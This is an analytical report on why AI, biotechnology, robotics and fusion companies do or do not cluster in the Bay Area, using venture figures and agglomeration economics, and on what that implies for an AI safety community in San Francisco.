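# Why emerging technology fields cluster in San Francisco, and what that implies for building the AI safety community

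## The question and the background it needs

The San Francisco Bay Area, a region of nearly eight million people in northern California, has been a centre of the computer industry for more than half a century. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable general AI models, have their headquarters in the city of San Francisco. Many of the people who work on AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from advanced AI, also live in the region. But their best-known offices are across the bay in Berkeley, and some organisers think these offices should be closer to the two companies.

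In April 2026 one of those organisers, Austin (2026), offered $500 in *Manifund Essay Prize* for the best essay answering "How to create a flourishing EA & AI safety scene in San Francisco?" EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. Austin wrote that "The race to build AI is going on in SF" and asked, "So why is the AI safety scene here so weak?" Austin suggested that entrants look for lessons in Berkeley, London and Washington, and in startups, the climate movement and religions.

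Austin Chen runs Manifund, a nonprofit platform that mostly funds AI safety projects. Chen's other ventures include Mox, a shared office and events venue in San Francisco (Manifund, *How to spend 100x more on safety*, talk notes, 2025). Mox grew out of an earlier version of this question. In a March 2025 fundraising post, Chen asked why all the safety hubs were in Berkeley when so much important AI work went on in San Francisco. The leaders of several existing groups had no good answer, but they agreed that the city should have a hub and hoped somebody else would build it.

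So the person who set the 2026 question had already decided that San Francisco needed a safety scene, had opened a venue to create one, and offered membership of it as part of the prize. In the winners' announcement, *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, Austin justified the category by the city's talent, funding and closeness to the AI companies. This doesn't make the question a bad one, but "weak" is an organiser's judgement made without any measurement, and the prompt rests on the assumption that a safety community belongs wherever the companies are.

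That assumption rests on three linked claims. The first is that new technologies in general gather in the Bay Area, and that AI is not a special case. Biotechnology, robotics and fusion (energy from joining atomic nuclei) are useful comparisons because they all attract investors and ambitious young companies, and any of them could have clustered somewhere else.

The case for joining a cluster also depends on why it formed. If companies gather because working near one another makes them better at what they do, others have a reason to join them. If they gather because the founders happened to live nearby, or because investors disliked travelling, newcomers might pay high rents for very little benefit.

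Even with a good explanation of why companies cluster, the hardest step is applying it to a community whose product nobody buys. A company can measure what it gains from its neighbours in sales or share price, but a safety group usually gives its research away, and its success may consist of an accident that never happens. It is also unclear what purpose being nearby would serve. Mox's planning notes for 2026 list several possible purposes for a San Francisco scene, including introducing safety people to company staff, training newcomers, and building "an independent counterweight to labs". People who want to befriend an AI company's staff have an obvious reason to live near them. People who want to organise protests against the company may need to be near too, though a little distance might help the counterweight stay independent.

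Some organisations with nothing to sell also choose the city. The British government's AI institute, UK AISI, explained in *Announcing our San Francisco office* that the office would help it hire, work closely with its American counterpart and engage with AI researchers. A company might have given much the same reasons. Other organisations only visit. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, reported that a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety group in Beijing, went to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 to brief technical staff.

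### San Francisco, Berkeley and Silicon Valley

San Francisco is at the northern tip of a peninsula, between the Pacific and the bay. OpenAI leased nearly a million square feet for its headquarters in Mission Bay, on the city's eastern shore, according to The Real Deal (2025), a property-trade publication. Mission Bay was for years the base of the city's biotechnology companies, and GovTech describes a wave of AI startups following OpenAI there. Anthropic's offices are downtown, on and around Howard Street. The Real Deal (2026) reported that by April 2026 the company was leasing roughly a million square feet in the area and planned to start moving into a new headquarters at 300 Howard Street in 2027.

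Berkeley is across the bay from San Francisco, in the East Bay, and a bridge and a train line connect the two. The city has the University of California, Berkeley, several shared offices for AI safety researchers, and research groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research, which study how to keep advanced AI under control. Oakland, a much larger city, borders Berkeley.

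Stanford University is about 35 miles south of San Francisco, beside Palo Alto. Silicon Valley is a loose name for the towns from the area around Stanford down to San Jose. Google, Apple and the chip designer Nvidia have their headquarters there, as do many venture capital firms, which invest in young companies in return for a share of ownership.

Stanford and Berkeley, which are outside San Francisco at opposite ends of the region, both produce academic work on AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counts 93 AI safety articles from Stanford and 87 from Berkeley between 2019 and 2024.

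People often use "San Francisco" to mean the whole region, which causes confusion. For example, Works in Progress' *Clusters rule everything around me* (2020) lists "San Francisco" as having 2.5 percent of the American population. That is about eight million people, so the figure must be for the region, since the city has only about a quarter of one percent.

The region's borders have changed too. According to SPUR (2018), a local planning and policy group, a 1914 report defined the Bay Area as eleven counties. Planners during the Second World War settled on the nine that touch the bay, and regional agencies have used those borders since the 1950s. SPUR kept the nine counties for most purposes, partly because so much data is reported for them, but concluded that the right boundary depends on the problem. Commuters cross the nine-county line every day, and for some questions SPUR prefers a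 21-county "megaregion" that includes Sacramento.

The official definitions give very different populations. The city figure comes from the California Department of Finance's *Population Estimates for California Cities* (2026), and the nine-county figure comes from the Metropolitan Transportation Commission (MTC), the regional transport agency. City Population's *San Francisco* and *San Jose* reproduce Census Bureau figures for the two statistical areas.

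| Area | What it takes in | Population |
|---|---|---|
| City of San Francisco | One city, which is also a county | 845,658 (January 2026) |
| San Francisco–Oakland–Fremont metropolitan area | The city, the East Bay and neighbouring counties, but not San Jose, Stanford or most of Silicon Valley | 4.65 million (2024) |
| Nine-county Bay Area | Every county that touches the bay | 7.7 million |
| San Jose–San Francisco–Oakland combined area | The nine counties' core plus outlying counties that exchange commuters with it | 9.14 million (2025) |

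The largest of these has almost eleven times the population of the smallest. The city also has a second official total, 826,079 for July 2025, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *San Francisco County, California*. The metropolitan area in the second row is the most misleading, because it carries San Francisco's name but leaves out the places that made the region famous, including San Jose, the Bay Area's biggest city.

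Whether a company's move counts as a gain can depend on whether we count by city or by region. The Real Deal's *Latest AI leases in SF bet on new Salesforce Tower, SoMa HQs* (2026) reported that Zyphra, an AI startup, was moving from Palo Alto to a San Francisco skyscraper, which adds a company to the city but not to the Bay Area. Similarly, in Austin's puzzle, AI safety people are missing from the city where the AI companies are, but they are already in the region, so at that scale the complaint is about a bridge with bad traffic. Whether that bridge matters is a serious question, but it concerns a few miles, while the usual arguments for moving to the Bay Area concern hundreds or thousands. This report therefore uses "San Francisco" for the city alone and "the Bay Area" for the region around the bay.

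### Clusters and the gains from being close

A cluster is a place with many more firms and workers in one industry than you would expect for its size. A town with 1 percent of a country's people and 15 percent of its robotics companies has a robotics cluster, but a city with 5 percent of each does not, however many companies that is. Works in Progress applies this test to employment, patents and research spending, and finds that very large cities such as New York can be hard to classify because the citywide average can hide a dense cluster in one district.

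Economists also use "cluster" in a wider sense. In *Defining Clusters of Related Industries*, Delgado, Porter and Stern group industries that share knowledge, skills, inputs or customers, and look for places where the whole group concentrates. By that definition, an AI cluster would include chip designers and perhaps specialised investors, as well as the companies that train models. The measured size of a cluster therefore depends on which places and which industries the researcher includes.

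Agglomeration economies are the gains that firms and workers get from being near many others. For example, an engineer who loses a job in a big cluster can find another without moving house, and an employer there can find an engineer with a rare skill. Clusters also have higher rents and wages, so anyone deciding whether to join one has to weigh these costs against the gains. Works in Progress notes that founders will pay three times the national average in rent to live in Silicon Valley or Manhattan. High costs are at least as hard on a charity with a fixed grant as on a company.

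### The people in question

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy workers, funders and volunteers who try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. They work in AI companies, universities, governments and small nonprofits. The field is small. In notes for essay writers, Austin suggests that perhaps a thousand people work in it full time, and guesses that Anthropic employs half of the technical researchers, weighted by talent. If that guess is anywhere near right, much of the community's technical strength is already in San Francisco, at one company, which complicates the puzzle.

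Nobody has a firm headcount for the AI safety field. In the spring of 2026 a contractor for MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, tried to list every AI safety organisation with its staff and spending. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), the contractor's informal account, explains why the totals are uncertain. One person appeared in senior roles at four organisations. One programme for young researchers devoted only an estimated 10 to 25 percent of its effort to AI, so whoever does the counting has to decide whether to include that share. The count also left out the contractor, who spent weeks on the project.

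The community's edges are also blurred because many people worry about AI without belonging to it, or even liking it. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for NPR, the American public radio network, describes the debate as a contest among many factions instead of two sides. A city could be full of people with strong views about AI risk and still have a weak "scene" in the essay prize's sense, which refers to a particular social world.

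Two overlapping movements shaped that world. One is effective altruism, whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The movement formed around 2010 and gave much of its early attention to global poverty, but many members later came to see AI as more pressing. Its donors paid for a large part of the early work on AI safety.

The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a website for essays on how to think clearly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, was among the first to argue at length that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Berkeley is the community's centre, and its members run some of the institutions that safety researchers there depend on.

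Community building means bringing people into a field and connecting them with one another. *Field Building Projects*, from the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives a typical list of activities: workshops, competitions, social events, fellowships and online resources. Only some of these activities require meeting in person, so the case for any particular city depends on the activity.

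A hub can be a city where AI safety people work and meet in person, or a single shared building. Berkeley is a hub city and contains several hub buildings. Mox is a hub building that had 183 members in early 2026, and its founders hope it will help make San Francisco a hub city.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Counts of companies, jobs and investment can establish where an industry is, if the geographic boundaries are drawn sensibly, but not why it is there. Economic theory suggests possible reasons, and histories show which of them operated in a given place. But Silicon Valley developed only once, so historians cannot compare it with a version in which Stanford made different decisions.

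Statistical studies partly solve this problem by comparing many cities, or by following the same people as they move between them. But able and ambitious people choose to go to big clusters, so a cluster can seem to make people productive when it has only attracted productive people. Occasionally an outside event, such as a change in the law, alters conditions in one place but not in another, and economists can use this "natural experiment" to tell cause from coincidence.

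Deliberate experiments give even stronger evidence about cause. Researchers randomly assign people to desks, rooms or groups, then watch who talks to whom and what comes of it. But two desks in one office are only a few metres apart, so we can infer little from such results alone about whether an organisation should move from London to California, or from Berkeley to San Francisco.

There is less evidence about the AI safety community itself, and it consists of organisers' records and arguments. These organisers usually have a venue to fill or a grant to win, so there is reason to be careful with their conclusions, though they also know things that no outsider does. The larger problem is the lack of a comparison. Mox counted 377 events in its first year or so, but that number doesn't show how many guests would otherwise have gone to Berkeley, or what any of them did differently afterwards.

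## Where AI, biotechnology, robotics and fusion companies are located

The first of the three claims is that new technologies in general gather in the Bay Area. Several organisations' counts of jobs, companies and investment by place show that this is true of AI, though the size of the lead depends heavily on the measure. It is only partly true of biotechnology and robotics, and it is false for fusion.

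### AI

*Mapping the AI economy* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Brookings, sorts 195 American metropolitan areas into six tiers using 14 measures of talent, innovation and adoption (how much local organisations use AI). The top tier, the "Superstars", contains only San Francisco and San Jose. Below it are 28 "Star Hubs" that did well on all three counts, and then four tiers of areas with gaps or weaknesses.

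The Bay Area had 13 percent of all AI-related job postings. It is clearly a cluster, since that is more than six times what its size would predict: the San Francisco and San Jose metropolitan areas have about 2 percent of the US population. The other 87 percent of postings were elsewhere. One likely reason is that many AI jobs involve using the technology, and employers such as a hospital in Ohio can advertise those. Brookings found that 79 metropolitan areas it called "Nascent Adopters" lagged in talent and research but had notable adoption. It also found that AI activity was starting to spread to more areas, though only modestly.

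Investment is far more lopsided. In the second quarter of 2026 Bay Area companies raised $98.6 billion in 761 deals, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly count by a financial data company and the American venture capitalists' trade association. The regional totals cover startups in every industry. But AI companies received 86 percent of American venture money in the first half of the year, so the totals mostly reflect AI. Dividing each region's figures by the national sum gives these shares:

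| Region, April to June 2026 | Deals | Share of deals | Money raised | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | 761 | 21% | $98.6 billion | 69% |
| New York | 523 | 14% | $11.7 billion | 8% |
| Los Angeles | 228 | 6% | $8.9 billion | 6% |
| Boston | 202 | 6% | $5.1 billion | 4% |
| Seattle | 85 | 2% | $1.5 billion | 1% |
| Rest of the country | 1,854 | 51% | $18.0 billion | 13% |

Bay Area companies raised 69 percent of the money raised nationally that quarter in 21 percent of the deals, and a single Anthropic round accounts for more than half of that gap. Anthropic raised $65 billion, about two-thirds of the Bay Area's total and 45 percent of the country's. Without that round, the Bay Area's share of the money drops to 43 percent, while its share of deals stays at 21 percent. The $65 billion includes $15 billion that investors had committed earlier.

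The 43 percent is still twice the Bay Area's share of deals because its other rounds are also large. Excluding Anthropic's, Bay Area rounds averaged about $44 million that quarter, compared with about $16 million in the rest of the country.

The Bay Area's share of deals has been fairly steady for a decade. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) puts it at 22 percent for the first three quarters of 2025, the second-highest share in ten years. Kyle Stanford (2026), in the PitchBook analyst's note *Differentiating VC Returns by Series Across US Regions*, found that it had fallen below 20 percent in only two of those years, while the region's share of the money had varied between 24 and 57 percent from year to year. So the recent surge in funding comes mainly from a few companies raising enormous sums, and the region's share of the country's startups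 has changed much less.

AI funding worldwide is also concentrated in the Bay Area. HumanX, which runs an AI conference in San Francisco and has an interest in the city's prominence, worked with Crunchbase, a startup database, on a report about 2025. HumanX's *AI Investment Doubles to $211B as Bay Area Cements Role* (2026) gives the world total as $211 billion. Bay Area companies raised $126 billion of that, about 60 percent, in 22 percent of the deals (TechBriefly, 2026). American companies together raised $166 billion, so the Bay Area received about three-quarters of the American total.

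*Bay Area Startups Raised 154 Billion in 2025 Alone* (Walker, 2026) used figures for all industries from another database, Dealroom, and found that the next ten startup centres had raised $118 billion between them.

Carta, where Walker works, keeps share records for startups. Its data are a useful check because they leave out most of the giant funding rounds. *Ranking the top startup ecosystems of 2025* (Dowd, 2026) reports that Bay Area startups on Carta raised $39.9 billion in 2025, or 41.3 percent of the national total. That implies a national total of about $97 billion, while PitchBook and NVCA count $319 billion for the same year. The Bay Area's share on Carta is close to the 43 percent that remained after removing Anthropic. For AI companies alone, the share on Carta is 51 percent, according to Carta's *There Is No Next Silicon Valley Bay Area Stands Alone*, so about half of American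 investment in ordinary AI startups goes to the Bay Area.

These figures all cover the region, and few counts separate out the city. PitchBook and NVCA do list the home cities of 15 leading unicorns (private startups worth $1 billion or more). Eight are in San Francisco, including Anthropic and OpenAI, the two most valuable by a wide margin. Two more are elsewhere in the Bay Area, Stripe (payments) in South San Francisco and Waymo (self-driving taxis) in Mountain View. The other five are in Southern California, New York and Massachusetts.

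Another problem with using venture figures to locate AI work is that they count all of a company's funding at its headquarters, although AI companies spend much of it on computing in distant data centres. They also leave out what established companies spend from their own revenue. Google and Meta are in Silicon Valley, but Microsoft and Amazon are in the Seattle area, and Google DeepMind, one of the few frontier companies, has its headquarters in London. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, both in Hangzhou, have also relied largely on funding from their own corporate groups.

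New York is the Bay Area's main American rival, with two-thirds as many deals but far less money. Fortune (2026), looking back on New York's startup scene, concluded that the AI boom had put San Francisco back on top. New York's successes include the software companies MongoDB and Datadog, each worth around $50 billion, while investors had valued San Francisco's Anthropic at $965 billion by mid-2026.

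### Biotechnology

Boston matches the Bay Area in biotechnology and surpasses it by several measures. The National Institutes of Health, the American government's main funder of medical research, gives more per resident to Massachusetts than to any other state, mostly through Boston's universities and teaching hospitals. The Bay Area's biggest recipients are the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford. Boston also has the most laboratory space in the country, followed by the Bay Area. Developers in both regions overbuilt during the pandemic, and by 2025 much of the space was empty.

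Venture totals across all industries are a poor guide to where biotechnology companies are located. Boston companies raised $5.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about a twentieth of the Bay Area's total, but most of that gap comes from AI. In Kyle Stanford's data, 69 percent of New England startups raise a second round, compared with 66 percent in the Bay Area and 60 percent nationally. New England is the only region ahead of the Bay Area. Stanford links this to the region's many biotechnology and drug companies, which raise money on a different schedule from software companies. The higher rate therefore reflects the kind of companies New England has, and not necessarily how good they are.

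The venture capital firm Lightspeed argues that the old division between healthcare companies in Boston, finance in New York and technology in the Bay Area is blurring. The Bay Area also has a solid share in every sector in Carta's data, so its biotechnology industry is more than a sideline.

Much of the Bay Area's biotechnology industry is outside San Francisco. The industry's best-known centre is South San Francisco, a separate city and the home of Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies.

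### Robotics

Silicon Valley Robotics, a local trade body with an interest in promoting the region, counts about 1,000 robotics and "physical AI" companies in the Bay Area, with more than $50 billion in investment by the end of 2025. It describes the region as the most concentrated robotics centre in the world but gives no figures for anywhere else, so readers can't check that ranking from its count. The category is also broad, covering sensors and control software as well as robots.

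Self-driving cars probably account for much of the money. Waymo alone had raised a total of $27.1 billion by June 2026, according to PitchBook and NVCA. The two companies labelled "robotics & drones" on their list of 15 leading unicorns are both outside the Bay Area. Anduril is in Costa Mesa, near Los Angeles, and Shield AI is in San Diego. Both make autonomous military aircraft. Carta's figures also show that Los Angeles is strong in hardware.

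Pittsburgh and Boston owe their place in robotics partly to Carnegie Mellon and MIT. Pittsburgh has Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, and a group of younger robotics companies, but its startups raise much less money than the Bay Area's. Crow (2026), in *Pittsburgh startups raised $168M in Q3*, reported 22 rounds across all industries in the third quarter of 2026, with three deals supplying 80 percent of the money. The largest, at $97 million, was for chips. Excluding Anthropic's round, Bay Area companies raised $168 million about every half day in the previous quarter. Boston's suburbs have Boston Dynamics, known for its walking robots, and Amazon's warehouse-robot division.

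None of these places has the manufacturing base of Shenzhen, in southern China. DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, is based there, close to suppliers of motors, batteries and sensors. Chinese factories also install more industrial robots each year than the rest of the world combined. American venture data is a poor way to compare Shenzhen with the Bay Area, because Chinese robotics companies also get money from the state and from sales of existing products.

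The Bay Area probably has more robotics startups and more robotics investment than any other American region, but there is no good evidence that it leads Shenzhen. Companies that make physical robots are also more scattered than companies that train AI models. The field is growing quickly. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports, from Crunchbase data, that robotics companies worldwide raised at least $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A ranking based on a few large rounds could therefore change within a year.

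### Fusion

Fusion companies do not cluster in San Francisco. By the end of 2025, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, in Devens, Massachusetts, had raised nearly $3 billion, the most private money of any American fusion company. TAE Technologies, in Orange County in Southern California, had raised about $1.3 billion, and Helion, in Everett, north of Seattle, about $1 billion. General Atomics, an older company in San Diego, operates the government's largest magnetic fusion experiment.

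The Bay Area has some fusion companies, including Pacific Fusion in Fremont. Investors promised it more than $900 million, to be paid in stages as it meets its targets, but it has since chosen Albuquerque, New Mexico, for its main research and manufacturing site. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, about 40 miles east of San Francisco, runs the world's largest laser-fusion experiment, and a few newer companies hope to build on its method. Of the combined funding of the four best-funded companies, the Bay Area has roughly a seventh, Washington state a little more, Southern California about a fifth and Massachusetts nearly half.

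That ranking isn't stable either. Todd Bishop (2026) reported in *Rocket fuel*, for the Seattle technology news site GeekWire, that Helion raised another large round in the third quarter of 2026.

Bay Area investors have put plenty of money into fusion companies based elsewhere. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invested $375 million in Helion in 2021, but the company stayed near Seattle even though its founders had every opportunity to move. Helion is evidence against the claim that ambitious new technology naturally ends up in San Francisco.

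### Where new technologies start, and how slowly they spread

Four fields are a small sample, chosen because they are fashionable. A better test is to look at where every important new technology of the past few decades began. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) did something close to this for the United States in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Their 2023 working version describes the method in detail.

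The economists began with the full text of about three million patents that American inventors applied for between 1976 and 2014. They broke the text into short phrases, mainly pairs of words, and looked for phrases that were absent before 1970 and later appeared repeatedly in influential patents. Many of these had nothing to do with technology, so they looked each one up in Wikipedia and kept those that led mainly to pages about technologies. This removed phrases such as "climate change", which is a problem, and "performance metrics", which is management language. The remaining 1,899 phrases describe 1,286 technologies.

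They then assigned each technology an "emergence year", the year when mentions of it in patents first accelerated sharply, and "pioneer locations", the urban areas where the inventors of most of its early patents lived.

To find out which technologies mattered to business, the researchers searched the transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies answer investors' questions. They counted a technology as "disruptive" if it came up in at least 100 calls between 2002 and 2019. Only 276 technologies qualified, including cloud computing, smartphones and machine learning. Of the 51 million online job adverts from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned any of the new technologies, 39 million mentioned a disruptive one.

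Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor produced 56 percent of the disruptive technologies in the United States. Invention was more concentrated for these commercially important technologies than for new technologies in general. Five urban areas (San Jose, San Francisco, New York, Seattle and Boston) produced 42 percent of the patents that mentioned a disruptive technology, compared with 33 percent of those that mentioned any new technology.

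The 56 percent figure covers the Northeast Corridor as well as Silicon Valley. The corridor runs more than 400 miles from Boston to Washington and is home to about 50 million people, so it is much less concentrated than Silicon Valley. The researchers found 41 percent of disruptive technologies' pioneer locations in California, including Los Angeles and San Diego, so the Bay Area's share must be lower. That would still be a large share for a region with less than 3 percent of the population, but most disruptive technologies started elsewhere.

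The second result is that jobs in a new technology spread out slowly. For each technology, the economists compared its share of jobs across 917 urban areas and calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. It would be zero if the technology were equally common in every area, and it rises as the jobs become more concentrated. The coefficient fell by 18.5 percent in the first decade after a technology emerged. At that pace, complete dispersal would take more than 50 years. Because the job adverts cover only ten years, this figure is a projection from technologies of different ages and is best read as "several decades".

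High-skill jobs spread even more slowly. In a technology's emergence year, 57 percent of the job adverts mentioning it required a college degree, at a time when about 30 percent of Americans had one. That share fell by only about a quarter of a percentage point a year, so half the adverts still required a degree after 30 years. As a technology matured, jobs using it appeared across the country and tended to need less education. Jobs in research, development and production stayed in and around the pioneer locations, which kept a disproportionate share of the high-skill work for about four decades.

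The researchers list three limits. The person hired may differ from the one the job advert asked for. The data covers the jobs that new technologies create but not the jobs they destroy. And employers stop mentioning a technology once it becomes universal, just as adverts for typists now don't mention electricity. This could make an old technology's jobs seem scarcer or more concentrated than they are.

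The results fit Brookings' finding that AI use is spreading across the country while the Bay Area dominates AI research and talent. If AI follows the average of these earlier technologies, its leading research jobs will stay near where they are now for longer than most organisations plan ahead. But the earlier technologies varied widely, and fusion, which has hardly begun to produce ordinary jobs, may yet develop a centre somewhere unexpected.

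### Signs of dispersal

In *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge*, published by PitchBook on 4 December 2026, Jacob Robbins reported that New York had overtaken the Bay Area in fund closings by emerging managers for the first time in 20 years. Emerging managers are investors who have raised few funds so far, and a closing is when they finish raising money for a fund.

Of 70 venture funds smaller than $200 million announced in 2024, Lightspeed counted 20 in New York and 20 in the Bay Area.

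This is a count of funds, and the money is still distributed very differently. In 2025, venture firms headquartered in the Bay Area received 55 percent of investors' new commitments and firms in New York received 9.9 percent, according to Kyle Stanford. Early in 2026 one Bay Area firm, Andreessen Horowitz, raised $15 billion, as much as 75 funds of $200 million each. A fund's address is also a poor guide to where it invests, since a new manager in Manhattan can back a startup in San Francisco.

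Seattle startups raised $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the most in at least a decade, while the national total fell 40 percent from the quarter before. But the biggest rounds that Bishop names went to a rocket company (Stoke Space), a software company (Temporal) and a fusion company (Helion), so the record does not simply reflect AI moving north from the Bay Area. Seattle's total was less than 4 percent of what Bay Area companies had raised in the previous quarter, or about a tenth excluding Anthropic's round.

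Pre-seed funding, the first outside money a startup receives, has also shifted slightly. Carta's *Six ways the map of U.S. pre-seed funding shifted* reports that the combined share going to Florida, Georgia, North Carolina, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia rose from about 16 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 18 percent in the second quarter of 2026. That is still well below those states' share of the U.S. population, which is more than a quarter. Founders can also raise pre-seed money before they have to decide where to grow the company.

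A bigger dispersal five years earlier didn't last. While many people worked from home during the pandemic, the Bay Area's share of American deals fell below 20 percent in both 2021 and 2022. Venture firms in Miami and Austin raised more money in those years than in any others of the decade, and investors in 70 places closed a fund in 2022. In 2025, according to Kyle Stanford, investors in only 35 places did. Miami firms had their worst year since 2018, and Austin firms raised just $0.2 million apart from one fund of nearly $1 billion.

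## Why firms and people gather in one place

According to different economic theories, companies may gather in the Bay Area because their neighbours help them, because their founders already lived nearby, or because no company wants to be the first to leave.

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the English economist Alfred Marshall described towns that specialised in a single trade. He thought an industry tended to stay in a town for a long time because people in the same trade gained so much from being near one another. The industry often started there for a physical reason, as when Sheffield took up cutlery because the local grit made excellent grindstones. Other industries started by accident, or because a king had settled foreign craftsmen in the town.

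Marshall wrote that in a town built around one industry, the secrets of the trade were "as it were in the air". Children picked them up without trying, and people built on one another's new ideas. Suppliers opened nearby and could afford expensive, specialised machines because they ran them constantly for many small customers. Employers could reliably find skilled workers, and skilled workers could reliably find jobs. The owner of an isolated factory could struggle to replace a specialist, and a specialist who lost that job had nowhere else to go. Marshall added that employers and workers who have fallen out prefer to part ways, which is easier in a town with many employers.

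### Sharing, matching and learning

*Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies* (Duranton and Puga, 2003) groups theories of these gains by mechanism rather than by whether a firm is looking for workers, suppliers or ideas, because a single model can describe the search for all three. The mechanisms are sharing things that are costly to provide, matching people with jobs, and learning from others.

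Their example of sharing is an ice hockey rink. A thousand people can share one rink, but they can't each have a thousandth of a rink. As more people use it, the cost per person falls, until the ice gets crowded and some skaters live too far away.

No single facility is expensive enough to explain a whole city, so Duranton and Puga also model the combined effect of many small suppliers. Each supplier has a fixed setup cost, so a larger local industry can support more of them, and the firms that buy from them do better with a wider choice. Output in the model is Y = L^(1 + ε), where L is the industry's local workforce and ε (epsilon) measures how much firms gain from variety. If ε were 0.05, a number chosen only for illustration, doubling the workforce would raise output per worker by about 3.5 percent.

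Duranton and Puga model matching with skills as points around a circle. Each employer needs the skill at one point, and workers are spread evenly around the circle. A worker whose skill differs from the one the employer needs pays for the misfit, perhaps through retraining. When the workforce grows, more firms open, but the number of firms rises only with the square root of the workforce, because firms have to compete for staff. If the workforce quadruples, the number of firms doubles, so each firm spreads its fixed costs over twice as many workers and the average misfit halves.

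The average worker's income in this model is β − 1.25 × √(αμ/L), where α is the fixed cost of running a firm, μ is the cost of misfit, and β is what a worker produces before those costs. The gap between income and β therefore also halves when L quadruples. For example, an engineer who knows how to test surgical robots might have to take a general engineering job in a small town, but in a big enough cluster some company needs that exact skill.

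Large clusters also help when nobody knows which companies will grow. If one startup collapses while its neighbour is expanding, the neighbour can hire the staff. Duranton and Puga describe a model by Gerlach, Rønde and Stahl in which two firms each make a risky investment. Being neighbours helps most when each has a 50 percent chance of success, because the chance that exactly one succeeds is then 50 percent. If each had a 90 percent chance, it would be only 18 percent. This helps to explain why makers of unproven technology might want to be near each other more than established cement companies would.

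In the learning model, young workers can acquire a skill only by meeting people who already have it. Those people live in cities, and the chance of learning is higher in a city with more of them. Suppose that living in the city costs an extra $20,000 in each half of a career, and that the skill raises earnings in the second half by $100,000. Young workers who move there pay the first $20,000 whether or not they learn the skill. Those who learn it and stay gain $80,000 in the second half, after paying the city's extra cost again. Moving is therefore worthwhile if the chance of learning is at least 25 percent. Learners also pay their teachers, but this doesn't change the result because they earn the fees back later by teaching others.

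In this model, workers who fail to learn leave for somewhere cheaper, and skilled workers stay only because pupils pay them to teach. This is relevant to a field such as AI safety, where much of the teaching is unpaid advice from busy people.

Firms can learn from each other when employees change jobs. California courts don't enforce non-compete agreements, which bar employees from leaving to work for a rival. Works in Progress argues that this helped Silicon Valley overtake Boston in software, because developers at large companies often left to start competitors and took the best current methods with them. The original employers lost out, but the region's other companies learned the methods sooner. This is an example of a knowledge spillover, in which useful knowledge passes between people or firms without payment.

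### Why one place can host unrelated industries

These models make it harder to explain why the Bay Area has several industries. If suppliers serve only their own industry, two unrelated industries in the same city raise each other's rents and slow each other's traffic without any benefit in return. Duranton and Puga show, following an older result by Vernon Henderson, that such a city ends up with only one industry. If one industry grows slightly, it attracts more suppliers, becomes more productive and pays higher wages, so workers leave the other industry until it disappears.

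A city can keep several industries if they have needs in common, as young technology companies do. They all need investors who can judge and advise a business with no profits, lawyers who can write the contracts that divide up its shares, and workers who will accept that their employer may not exist next year. As they grow, they need managers who have already taken a company from 20 people to 2,000. These people can work across technologies. For example, a lawyer who learned the job with chip companies can do it for AI companies, and investors can put the money they made from one technology into the next.

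Other inputs are specific to one field. Biotechnology companies need wet laboratories, which have the plumbing and ventilation for work with chemicals and living cells, and they often need a teaching hospital for trials. A fusion company may need the scientists and equipment of a particular national laboratory. A robotics company benefits from being near factories that can make a new motor in a few days.

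Suppose the Bay Area's general inputs are worth 5 to any young company, after subtracting the region's higher costs, and the best site for a field's special inputs is worth s. The company should choose the Bay Area if s is less than 5. For a software company, s is close to zero because it needs little beyond people and computers. For a fusion company, s could be 10. So fields that depend mainly on general inputs should cluster in the Bay Area more than fields that depend on special inputs, which may cluster just as tightly around their own laboratories or factories.

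This fits the pattern of AI, biotechnology, robotics and fusion companies, but it is a weak test, because the pattern was known beforehand and the judgements about which inputs matter to each field are rough. AI companies also seem to be an exception, since they need enormous amounts of specialised computing, which sounds like a field-specific input, but don't cluster around data centres. They don't have to, because they can use the computers from far away. An input attracts companies only if it is hard to use at a distance, and some general inputs, such as money, are not. Helion, for example, got money from Sam Altman while staying in the Seattle area. The Bay Area probably attracts companies more through advice, introductions and the chance to hire people than through money.

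Cities have come to specialise less by industry than by the kind of work they do, according to *The changing distribution of firms and workers across cities* (Puga, 2015). Management, business services and innovation concentrate in large urban areas, while manufacturing disperses to smaller ones. Seen this way, the Bay Area specialises in starting companies, whatever those companies make.

### Nursery cities

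A good place to start a company may not be a good place to run it later. In *Nursery Cities*, Duranton and Puga (2000) model a new firm that doesn't know the best way to make its product. One of several possible processes is ideal for the firm, but it can find out which only by making prototypes. It can try any process that other local firms already use.

A new firm may have to try several production processes to find the right one. In a diverse city it can do this without moving. A specialised city has only one of these processes, but production there is cheaper because all the firms share the same suppliers. A firm loses a period of production each time it moves. With six possible processes, a firm that went from one specialised city to the next would move two and a half times on average before settling, while a firm that started in a diverse city would move once, after finding the right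 process. If the loss from moving is large enough, but not so large that firms never leave, new firms pay extra to be in diverse cities and mature ones move to cheaper, specialised cities.

Duranton and Puga tested this on every complete relocation of a business establishment in France from 1993 to 1996. Of the 29,358 establishments that moved between local employment areas, 72 percent went from an area with above-median industrial diversity to one with above-median specialisation in their industry. The share was 93 percent in research and development and 88 percent in pharmaceuticals and cosmetics, but only 33 percent in furniture.

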